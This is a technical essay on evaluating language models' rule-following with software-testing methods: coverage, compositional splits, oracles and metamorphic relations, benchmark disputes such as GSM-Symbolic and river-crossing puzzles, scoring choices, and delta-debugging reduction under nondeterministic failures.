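Semantic rule coverage counts the rules of a formal semantics that apply when a program runs. For example, a while loop has one rule for when its condition is true and another for when it is false, so a program whose loop never starts applies only one of them. *Conformance Testing of Relational DBMS Against SQL Specifications* (2024) defines three levels of coverage for SQL. Keyword coverage checks that each keyword appears. Rule coverage checks that each semantic rule applies at least once, which is stricter because one keyword may have different rules for different inputs. Composite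 rule coverage measures which rules apply together in a query.

The bracket language has three evaluation rules, for digits, sums and differences. The expressions (1+2) and (5-3) exercise all three, so plain rule coverage is as weak here as production coverage. A composite criterion would also require a difference whose right part is a sum or another difference.

The way the rules are written can also hide gaps in the tests. *Feature-Sensitive Coverage for Conformance Testing of Programming Language Implementations* (Park, Youn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from JavaScript, whose specification defines + and - through a shared procedure. Once the addition tests have covered that procedure, a tool that removes redundant tests throws out most of the subtraction tests. JavaScript engines often have separate code for the two operators, so the discarded tests might have found bugs. Park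 and colleagues instead count each step of the procedure separately for each language feature that uses it. Using five coverage criteria, including several of this kind, they generated 237,981 tests and found 143 distinct bugs in eight JavaScript implementations.

The same caution applies to language models. A model that adds correctly may still subtract incorrectly, however similar the two rules are as written.

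### Same parts, different combinations

Researchers who control the training data can measure how much the combinations in the test differ from those the model has seen. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) call the individual generation rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. They keep the atoms in similar proportions in training and test data while making the compounds as different as possible. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

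If p is a feature's share of the training data and q its share of the test data, the two measures are

atom divergence = 1 - Σ p^0.5 q^0.5, summed over atoms,

compound divergence = 1 - Σ p^0.1 q^0.9, summed over compounds.

Both are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The small exponent on p makes compound divergence depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose every training expression has the shape ((a-b)-c) and every test expression has the shape (a-(b-c)), with the same mix of digits. The atom divergence is 0. If the two shapes are the only compounds we count, the compound divergence is 1. If just 1 percent of the training expressions have the test shape, it falls to 1 - 0.01^0.1, or 0.37. With an exponent of 0.5 it would still be 0.9. (Keysers and colleagues count many overlapping compounds and weight them to avoid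 counting the same structure twice.)

They used this method to build Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 English questions with answers. The model has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a large database of facts. In the three hardest splits of the data into training and test sets, atom divergence was 0.02 and compound divergence was about 0.7. Three neural architectures of the time failed to generalise to the new combinations, and their accuracy fell closely in line with rising compound divergence. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the same relationship held for architectures designed to handle new combinations.

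Compound divergence doesn't measure everything that makes a test hard. In the three hardest divisions, the training queries were on average 73 to 84 percent as long as the test queries, so the models had to produce longer outputs as well as new combinations. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) found that accuracy varied widely between divisions with the same compound divergence, both when models translated questions into queries and when they did the simpler task of recovering the questions' grammatical structure.

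The method also works on questions that people wrote. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) defines compounds from the target queries alone, so the tester doesn't need a set of rules that generates the questions. The tester still needs the training data, or a substitute such as the examples in the prompt.

### Coverage inside the network

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed an equivalent for neural networks, called neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore*. It is the share of a network's neurons, the small units that make it up, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

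The analogy is weak, because a neuron below the threshold still contributes to the calculation, and information in a network is usually spread over many neurons. Coverage can also become nearly complete after few inputs. If each neuron exceeded the threshold on a random tenth of inputs, a hundred inputs would leave only about 3 neurons in 100,000 uncovered, even if none of those inputs included a bracket after a minus.

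Later studies questioned whether neuron coverage tracks failures. Zenan Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that earlier successes probably came from searching for inputs that fool the network, not from the coverage itself. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues added higher neuron coverage to the goals of the search, and the resulting tests found fewer defects and looked less natural. Such experiments mostly used image-processing networks, so they don't settle the question for language models. Still, they give a tester little reason to prefer neuron coverage to coverage of the inputs and rules.

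### What a clean run supports

Suppose a model passes every test. If its failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1-p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent limit mentioned earlier:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. Besides holding only for the distribution that produced the tests, the limit requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to a set built feature by feature to satisfy a coverage criterion.

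A tester can sometimes extend the bound to another distribution. If no input is more than w times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the failure rate can be at most w times as high. For example, if one fuzzer nests three-digit expressions to the left 99 percent of the time and a second nests them each way equally often, right-nested expressions are 50 times as common under the second. A thousand clean tests from the first fuzzer then limit the failure rate under the second to 15 percent (50 times 0.3). This rules out the left-to-right heuristic, which fails on 22.5 percent of the second fuzzer's expressions. A hundred clean tests give a limit of 150 percent, which is too high to rule out any failure rate.

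Coverage shows where the sample has few tests. A tester could draw n random expressions for each of the 22 context-dependent requirements. If all of them pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident that all 22 failure rates are below about 6.1/n. The limit for a single requirement would be about 3/n, but it is higher here because all 22 limits have to hold at once. With 300 expressions for each requirement, or 6,600 in all, the limit is about 2 percent.

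Random tests also give an indication of how much they have left unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next input is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

For example, the brackets in a ten-digit expression can be nested in 4,862 ways, or shapes. In a thousand expressions drawn uniformly, about 814 shapes would appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next expression has a new shape is about 81 percent, which matches the true value. Five-digit expressions have only 14 shapes. After a thousand tests, almost certainly none would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be zero.

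The estimate assumes that the tests are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so it doesn't hold for a search that uses earlier failures to choose new tests. It also depends on what counts as a kind, because finer categories leave more kinds unseen. If the only kinds are "right" and "wrong", a run with no failures gives an estimate of zero, which is less informative than the 3/n bound.

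In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this kind of estimate to fuzzing. If every fault shows up as a new kind of behaviour, such as a new path through the program's code, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is an upper limit on the chance that it finds a new fault. Language models don't fit that assumption well when the kinds are nesting shapes, because a model may get (5-(3-0)) right and (5-(3-1)) wrong, though the two have the same shape.

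## Deciding the right answer for inputs nobody has seen

To measure a failure rate, a tester must know which answers are wrong. For the bracket language, a few lines of code can work out the right answer. A random 800-line program is harder, because nobody has run it before and no answer key exists. Software testers use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is correct, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem.

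Much fuzzing avoids the need to know the right answer by watching for crashes. A compiler should never crash on a valid program, so a crash reveals a fault even if the tester doesn't know what the program should have done. A language model's wrong answers give no such signal. A model asked for the value of (5-(3-1)) can return 1 as fluently as 3, with an equally confident explanation. Testing a model is therefore more like looking for programs that a compiler mistranslates without warning, which requires an oracle.

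### Computing the answer or building it in

The most direct oracle is a reference interpreter, an ordinary program that executes the input according to the rules under test. A parser can decide whether a string belongs to a language. Thimmaiah and colleagues used one interpreter for each of their two styles of formal semantics, and checked the human-written programs against known test outputs.

A reference interpreter can be wrong, or it can implement a slightly different language from the one being tested. Python evaluates every string in the bracket language correctly, but it also accepts 5-3, which the grammar forbids. It can also give the wrong answer for C programs that divide negative numbers. In C, -7 divided by 2 is -3 because whole-number division drops the fraction, but Python's whole-number division rounds down to -4, so a tester who relied on Python would mark a correct model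 wrong. Mistakes like this can go unnoticed for years in ordinary use, but a fuzzer is good at producing the inputs that trigger them.

The tester can also choose the answer first and build an input to match. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues did this in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) for PrEx, a test in which a model judges whether a program will run without an error. They started from valid programs and planted one of five errors, such as a division by zero or the use of a variable before its declaration.

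Labels made this way are correct only if the construction is. A planted division by zero causes no error if it sits in a branch that never runs, or if an operator swap exchanges * and / and so turns it into a multiplication. Running the finished program through an interpreter catches both mistakes.

### Comparing independent implementations

When no single implementation can be trusted, a tester can run several on the same input and look for disagreement. Yang and colleagues used Csmith this way to find silent compiler errors, compiling each random program with several compilers and comparing the results. They never saw a majority of the compilers agree on a wrong answer.

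However, independent authors sometimes make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

The risk is greater if the implementations are themselves language models, because they learn from overlapping text. If three models out of four ignore brackets after a minus sign, a majority vote will mark the fourth model's correct answer wrong. Disagreement between models is still useful for finding inputs to examine more closely.

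### Known links between answers

Sometimes a tester doesn't know either of two answers but does know how they should be related. Such a link is a metamorphic relation, and T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed testing software with them in 1998. In the bracket language, for any expressions X and Y,

value of (X + Y) = value of (Y + X)

value of (X - Y) = -1 × value of (Y - X)

The second relation catches the left-to-right heuristic, which gives 1 for (5-(3-1)) and -3 for ((3-1)-5). These should be negatives of each other, so at least one is wrong, although the relation doesn't show which. The first relation never catches the heuristic, because ignoring the brackets after a plus sign doesn't change the result. A model that answers 0 to everything satisfies both relations, so satisfying them doesn't show that a model's answers are right.

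The best-known test of this kind for language models changes the details of school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of such problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. The correct answer should stay the same when only a name changes, and can be calculated from the template's formula when a number changes.

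Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range of scores on the variants. Scores also differed between the 50 sets of variants, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

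Critics questioned both the statistics and the numbers in the variants. In the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov pointed out that scores on different sets of 100 questions will vary by chance. If a model gets each question right with probability p, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100p(1-p)). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1 percent on the variants, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Over 50 sets, chance alone would put the best and worst scores about 17 points apart, slightly more than the gap Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

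The variants could also be harder than the original questions. One template drew the total number of toys from between 100 and 500, while the original question had 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that arithmetic errors on the larger sums in this template would alone lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points. Its score fell by 5.9 points across all the templates. The same calculation for Llama 3 8B gave less than one point, and a single template isn't enough to establish whether harder arithmetic explains either model's drop.

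Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that its numbers were larger than the originals. They re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change, and in 4 of those the change was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers. With only 100 original questions to compare against, a real drop could miss significance, so the test doesn't rule one out in the other 12 models. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. Some of the effect may well have the cause Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed, but in far fewer models. The re-tested models were all small and are now well out of date.

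### Consistency in current models

In November 2026, Google researchers published a similar test of much stronger models, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model attempts each question four times and passes a family only if all sixteen answers are correct.

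The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right but passed only 85.8 percent of families on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single answers and 92.4 percent on families. Faisal reports family scores of 73.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6 percent for the weakest model.

We should expect a lower family score, since one wrong answer in sixteen fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would pass 0.978^16 of the families, or about 70 percent. It passed many more, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. These errors are more informative than random ones, because whatever those families have in common may be something the model can't reliably do.

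The scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test is also mostly about vision, with 79 families that use images and 57 that use text alone, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Only 8 families involve manipulating symbols strictly by rule, the skill grammar-based fuzzing tests.

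According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt at the seed questions, and the best models scored higher than that with single answers on the full set. The scores therefore don't show that people are more reliable, either.

### Questions with no single right answer

Some apparent failures are caused by the question itself. In another part of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark to each problem that should not have changed the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model in this test, by more than 65 percent for the worst affected.

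*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of this test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new remarks. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. One of the rejected remarks reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could change the points total. Scores fell about as much as in the original study with all 945 remarks, but by at most 2 points with the 117, and none of those smaller drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

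Many of the "failures" in the repeat were therefore reasonable readings of a bad question. It is less clear how far this explains the original result. The filter was itself a language model, and if it tends to act on irrelevant remarks, as the tested models may, it would label the remarks that mislead them as ambiguous. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36 percent of the remarks instead of 12 percent, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But the remark about small kiwis is not ambiguous, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Having human judges filter the remarks would have made the case for ambiguity stronger.

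People don't always agree on which questions are defective, though. For *BenchBench* (2026), a study of test questions written by language models, two people checked 146 questions. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 questions, or 3.4 percent, but their rate of agreement implies that they agreed on only one of the five. When the best models score in the high nineties, even a few percent of flawed questions may outnumber a model's real mistakes.

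Some C programs also have no single correct output, because the standard leaves the result of some operations undefined and a compiler may do anything with them. If a tester runs such a program and records what it prints, a model that predicts something else isn't wrong. For this reason, Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to avoid undefined behaviour.

A formal semantics can fill such gaps, but the label then depends on that semantics. One of the valid programs in Marinov and colleagues' paper finds a square root by repeatedly adding 1 to a variable that it declares but never initializes. The result would be undefined in C, so a model that judges by its knowledge of C could reasonably reject the program. It is valid in their language only if declaring a variable also gives it a starting value.

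### The river-crossing dispute

A question can also be clear and have no solution. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move the models proposed. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew, and the paper presented this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

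A reply by Alex Lawsen, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus listed as a co-author, pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no way to get everyone across, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke, but the objection was correct. The simulator checked whether a proposed solution worked, but not whether one existed. For six pairs, a computer could have checked this almost instantly, because twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can be in at most 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements.

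The objection doesn't apply to the smaller puzzles. Three pairs can cross in a boat for two in 11 trips, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, failed at that size as well. Yet it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river-crossing puzzles with more than two pairs may be rare on the web, which would fit a model that had learned typical cases.

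Later that year, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using only puzzles that have a solution. The models they tested solved some with more than 100 pairs. Six or more pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and then the solution is a simple loop in which two pairs go over and one pair comes back. For 100 pairs this takes 197 trips but hardly any thought, since nobody is separated from their partner. Three pairs with a boat for two is arguably the harder puzzle. If a test raised the number of pairs without fixing the size of the boat, the longer puzzles would not necessarily be harder.

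### Strings that are almost valid

In many tests, a model must decide whether a string belongs to a language, so the tester needs invalid strings as well as valid ones. Stringing symbols together at random almost always produces an invalid string. The bracket language, for example, uses 14 symbols, and only 8,000 of the roughly 20 billion possible nine-symbol strings are valid. But invalid strings made this way are very easy to reject.

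Suppose a model accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one, ignoring the symbols in between. Only 1 random string in 196 meets this condition, so the model rejects 99.5 percent of random strings. It also accepts every valid string of nine symbols, so it would score 99.7 percent on a test with equal numbers of valid and random strings.

Invalid strings one edit away from valid are much harder to recognize. Deleting any one symbol from (5-(3-1)) makes it invalid, but the same model would reject only one of the nine resulting strings, the one missing the first bracket. Results on tests in which models judge strings against an invented grammar, such as RELIC (2025), depend heavily on which kind of invalid string the tests use.

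Editing strings can introduce another shortcut. The length of every valid string in the bracket language is one more than a multiple of four (1, 5, 9 and so on), so a model could detect every deletion by counting symbols, without learning the grammar. Swapping two neighbouring symbols, as in (5-(31-)), keeps the length the same, so counting can't detect the error. Some edits, such as replacing the 3 with a 7, leave the string valid, so a parser has to check every edited string before it goes into the test.

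Marinov and colleagues apply the same principle to whole programs by matching each valid program with a faulty copy for each type of error, so a model can't tell valid programs from faulty ones by length or general style. The model also has to name the broken rule, so the test can distinguish a correct diagnosis from a lucky guess of "invalid".

A single accuracy figure is not enough for any test of this kind, because a model that accepts every string scores 50 percent on a balanced test and 90 percent on one where nine in ten strings are valid. Researchers should report the share of valid strings a model rejects separately from the share of invalid strings it accepts.

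### Scoring the answers

Even with a perfect oracle, the scoring rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a model must give the final values of ten variables and gets each right 95 percent of the time, independently. It scores 95 percent with partial credit, but about 60 percent if all ten values have to be right.

Exact scoring can also make a gradual weakness look like a sudden collapse. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 10-step task without an error 90 percent of the time, a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. Exact scoring is the right way to decide whether a model followed the rule throughout. The position of the first error helps show whether the model was getting worse or just had more chances to make a mistake.

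Some answers can't be scored until software has found them in the model's text. For the arithmetic problems, Długosz and colleagues looked for a number after the phrase "The final answer is" and, if there was none, took the last number in the response. That rule would misread "The value is 3, not 1" as 1. When they changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B often returned nothing. Counting those blanks as wrong mixes trouble with the format and trouble with arithmetic, but leaving them out could inflate the score of a model that returns nothing on hard questions. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 100 answers are unreadable, its score is 70 percent if the unreadable answers count as wrong and 78 percent if they are left out, so the tester should report the number of unreadable answers separately.

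Length limits cause a similar problem. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n - 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. Lawsen argued in a reply that a full list of moves for large puzzles would not fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. That can't be the whole explanation for their failures, because when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, the models still had trouble at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves.

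### Models that answer differently each time

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A tester can often prevent this by making the model always choose the most likely token, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that many reasoning models don't offer that setting.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each run, then over k runs

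chance of at least one right answer = 1 - (1-p)^k

chance that every answer is right = p^k

If a model has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on each of four independent runs, it has a 99.99 percent chance of being right at least once and a 66 percent chance of being right every time. Researchers write these measures as pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check the answers and keep a good one. Rule competence is closer to pass^k because it requires a right answer every time.

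Repeated runs can also distinguish models that score the same on a single run. Suppose one model has a 90 percent chance of being right on every expression, while another is always right on 90 percent of expressions and always wrong on the rest. Both score 90 percent on a single run, but over four runs the first is right every time on only 66 percent of expressions, compared with 90 percent for the second. A tester can also reproduce the second model's failures, which makes them easier to study.

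But a thousand correct answers to (5-(3-1)) are evidence about only one expression, so repeated runs can't replace new inputs. The 3/n limit on the failure rate applies only if n counts separately drawn inputs. Variants of one template aren't fully independent either, so the 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic provide less information than 5,000 unrelated ones would.

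## Shrinking a failure to its smallest form

Suppose a fuzzer finds that a model gets this expression wrong:

```
((4+(7-2))-((3-(8-1))+(6-5)))
```

The correct value is 12, and the model answers -2. The expression has eight digits, four levels of brackets, both signs and several negative intermediate values, and any of these might have caused the error. Shrinking means searching for a smaller input that still fails, which leaves fewer possible causes.

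### Delta debugging

The standard method is delta debugging, which Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used on web pages that crashed the Mozilla browser. It needs a failing input and an automatic test with three possible results: the failure occurs, it doesn't occur, or the result is unresolved, for example because the shortened input is invalid. The minimizing version of the algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

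1. Split the input into n pieces of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each piece alone. If one fails, keep only that piece and start again with n = 2.
3. If none does, test the input with each piece removed in turn. If one of these shortened inputs fails, keep it and continue with one piece fewer.
4. If none does, double n and repeat. Stop when every piece is a single element and no removal preserves the failure.

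In Zeller's example, the input has eight elements and the failure needs elements 1, 7 and 8. Neither half fails, so ddmin splits the input into four pairs. No pair fails alone, but the input still fails without 3 and 4. ddmin then removes 5 and 6 together, and later 2. Removing 1, 7 or 8 makes the failure disappear, so ddmin stops, having run 19 different tests. In the Mozilla case, ddmin cut 896 lines of HTML to a single line.

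The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing input may still exist, because removing two elements together might preserve the failure when removing either one alone doesn't. Finding the smallest failing input could require testing almost all 2^n subsets of an input with n elements.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method. Adding material to a failing input should leave it failing, the failure should have a single cause, and every shortened input should give a definite result. The bracket language violates the first assumption, because the left-to-right heuristic gets both (0-(0-1)) and (0-(0+1)) wrong but gets their sum right. The two errors cancel. In such cases ddmin still returns a 1-minimal result, but it can miss a smaller one.

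### Keeping the input valid

Deleting text usually breaks the syntax. To simplify (6-5) to 6, a reducer has to delete the opening bracket before the 6 and the three symbols after it. ddmin removes one unbroken stretch at a time, and no such removal turns one valid bracket expression into another. If its elements are single symbols, ddmin runs more than a hundred tests on the 29-symbol expression above and removes nothing. Deleting any one symbol makes the expression invalid, so the original is already 1-minimal and the guarantee doesn't help.

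Hierarchical delta debugging, by Ghassan Misherghi and Zhendong Su, parses the input into a tree, then runs ddmin on the nodes at each level, from the top down. It therefore deletes whole statements or expressions instead of arbitrary stretches of text. It can still delete something the grammar requires, such as the variable name in a declaration.

Sun, Li and colleagues' *Perses* uses the grammar during the reduction as well. It deletes a node only where the grammar allows it, and it can replace a node with a smaller one of the same kind from inside it, such as an if statement with the statement in its branch. On 20 C programs that triggered compiler bugs, its results averaged 2 percent of the size of those from plain delta debugging and 45 percent of those from the hierarchical method. It also took less than half as long as either.

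Both tree-based methods use ddmin on lists of nodes, and ddmin splits a list by the number of nodes, regardless of their size. *WDD* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest part of a split contained 8,752 tokens and the smallest 5. Splitting by size instead roughly halved the running time of hierarchical delta debugging.

Expressions in the bracket language have to be shrunk by replacement, because the grammar requires every operand. The table shows the main steps for a model that follows the left-to-right heuristic. The reducer first tries to replace an expression with one of its parts, and when that no longer works, it tries to change digits to 0.

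| Candidate | Correct value | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4+(7-2)) | 9 | 9 | passes |
| ((3-(8-1))+(6-5)) | -3 | -5 | fails, so keep it |
| (3-(8-1)) | -4 | -6 | fails, so keep it |
| (8-1) | 7 | 7 | passes |
| (3-8) | -5 | -5 | passes |
| (3-1) | 2 | 2 | passes |
| (0-(8-1)) | -7 | -9 | fails, so keep it |
| (0-(0-1)) | 1 | -1 | fails, so keep it |
| (0-(0-0)) | 0 | 0 | passes |

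The other possible reductions of (0-(0-1)) are (0-1), (0-0) and single digits, and the model gets all of them right. No smaller expression could expose this heuristic, because an expression with only one operation has no inner brackets to ignore.

Perses guarantees that a program's syntax is valid, but not that the program makes sense. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a replacement leaves a print statement that uses an undeclared variable. The program won't compile, but the reducer can't rule it out without testing it. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes how Hypothesis, a testing library for Python, gets around this problem. Hypothesis shrinks the list of random choices that the generator made, then runs the generator again on the shorter list, so every result is an input the generator could have produced. If a fuzzer keeps track of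 declared variables, as the one for PLSemanticsBench does, the shrunken programs will declare their variables too.

In the bracket language, a generator might encode a digit as 0 followed by its value, a sum as 1 and a difference as 2. The choices that produce (3-(8-1)) are then 2 0 3 2 0 8 0 1. Hypothesis shrinks toward shorter lists and, among lists of the same length, toward the one with the smaller number at the first place where they differ. The smallest failing list is 2 0 0 1 0 0 0 1, which produces (0-(0+1)). If the generator used 1 for a difference and 2 for a sum, the result would be (0-(0-1)). The numbering therefore determines the inner sign in the smallest form, so that sign isn't evidence about the model.

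When no grammar is available, *AutoDiDact* (Kumbhakern and Gopinath, 2026) infers enough structure from the failure test alone. It looks for a string, usually a space, that preserves the failure when inserted between words or symbols but not inside them. It also looks for pairs, such as brackets, that it can add or remove only together. On a 95-kilobyte C program that crashed a compiler, byte-level delta debugging used 232,803 tests and stopped at 45,061 bytes, when it could not remove any single byte without losing the failure. AutoDiDact reached 151 bytes in 3,023 tests. It found a usable separator in 75 of 125 inputs, and on those its results were 83 percent smaller than byte-level ones, with 37 percent fewer tests. It matched grammar-based reduction in size but needed nearly four times as many tests, so a tester who generated the input from a grammar should use that grammar.

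### When failure is a matter of chance

All of these methods rely on a test that gives the same result each time. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a reducer that runs each test only once can remove part of the input that is necessary to cause the failure, or keep a part that isn't.

Running each candidate ten times and accepting it if it fails at least once is a poor test, because it can accept inputs that the model rarely gets wrong. The test accepts an input with failure rate p with probability 1 - (1-p)^10, which is 89 percent for an input that fails 20 percent of the time and 18 percent for one that fails 2 percent of the time. A reducer that tries twenty inputs with a 2 percent failure rate has a 98 percent chance of accepting at least one. It then continues from that input, so it can end up with a tiny expression that the model almost always gets right.

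A threshold on the failure rate works better. Suppose the reducer accepts a candidate only if the model fails on it in at least five of ten runs. It will accept an input with a 2 percent failure rate less than once in a million tries, one with a 20 percent rate 3 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent rate 99 percent of the time. The tester should measure the original input's failure rate first and set the threshold to suit it. If the model gets the original wrong only 30 percent of the time, this rule would reject most reductions that preserve the failure.

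Running every candidate ten times takes a lot of compute, and most candidates need fewer runs. In sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. If the tester is deciding between failure rates of 80 percent and 20 percent, each wrong answer is four times as likely under the higher rate and each right answer is four times as likely under the lower, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A simple rule is to accept the candidate when wrong answers lead by three and reject it when right answers lead by three. This takes about five runs on average at either rate, and it accepts a candidate with a 20 percent failure rate only once in 65 times.

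Even so, a long reduction has many chances for error. If 100 candidates each have a 20 percent rate, requiring a lead of three would result in wrongly accepting at least one of them 79 percent of the time. Requiring a lead of five lowers this to 9 percent and takes about eight runs per candidate.

The tester must also re-test the final input on fresh runs, because the runs used to select it tend to overstate its failure rate. Suppose 50 candidates each fail 20 percent of the time, and the tester runs each one ten times. One or two will probably fail at least five times by luck. A tester who reported those runs would put the failure rate at 50 percent or more, while 100 fresh runs would show about 20 failures.

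In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) dealt with the same problem in an elevator dispatcher, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The arm's controller is a neural network that uses random noise to choose movements, so the same instruction in the same scene can succeed once and fail the next time. Their basic method runs every candidate repeatedly and accepts it if it reproduces the failure often enough. To save time, a second version accepts reductions provisionally, runs the full statistical check only when necessary, and goes back to an earlier input if the check fails. They don't claim the results are 1-minimal, because the process may follow a different path if repeated.

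Valle and colleagues found that reduced inputs often failed more reliably than the originals, and they suggest that reduction removes parts of the input that add irrelevant randomness. Something similar could happen with a language model, because a shorter expression gives it fewer chances to make unrelated mistakes. However, keeping the candidates that fail most often can also make the failure rate appear to rise through selection alone, so only new runs can show whether the rise is real.

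### Slippage

A reduced input can also fail for a different reason from the original. Software testers call this slippage, and *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022) describes it as one of the main challenges in building a reducer for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose a model ignores brackets after a minus sign and also, for an unrelated reason, answers 9 when asked for (0-9). A reducer that accepts any wrong answer could shrink an input that triggers the bracket error to (0-9), which has no inner brackets.

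With a compiler, a tester can often prevent slippage by requiring the reduced program to crash at the same place in the compiler's code. With a model, the tester can't simply require the same wrong answer, because the right answer changes as the expression shrinks. One option is to require the answer that a particular heuristic would give, such as the value from evaluating the expression left to right. This keeps the reduction on the same kind of failure, but the tester can only find a heuristic they already suspect.

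Valle and colleagues group the original input's failures by their measured characteristics and, by default, follow the largest group. A tester could do the same with a model's wrong answers, grouping them by type, such as a reversed sign or a missing operand. Slipped inputs are worth saving even though they don't explain the original failure, because a reproducible wrong answer to (0-9) refutes rule competence just as well as a bracket error does.

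### Reduction applied to models

In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, an early application of input shrinking to neural networks, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) preserved a model's prediction instead of a program's crash. They tested three kinds of network trained to detect security flaws in source code. They took flawed programs that a network had correctly flagged and shrank each one for as long as it compiled and the network still classified it as vulnerable. They then used a conventional code analyser to check whether the flaw remained.

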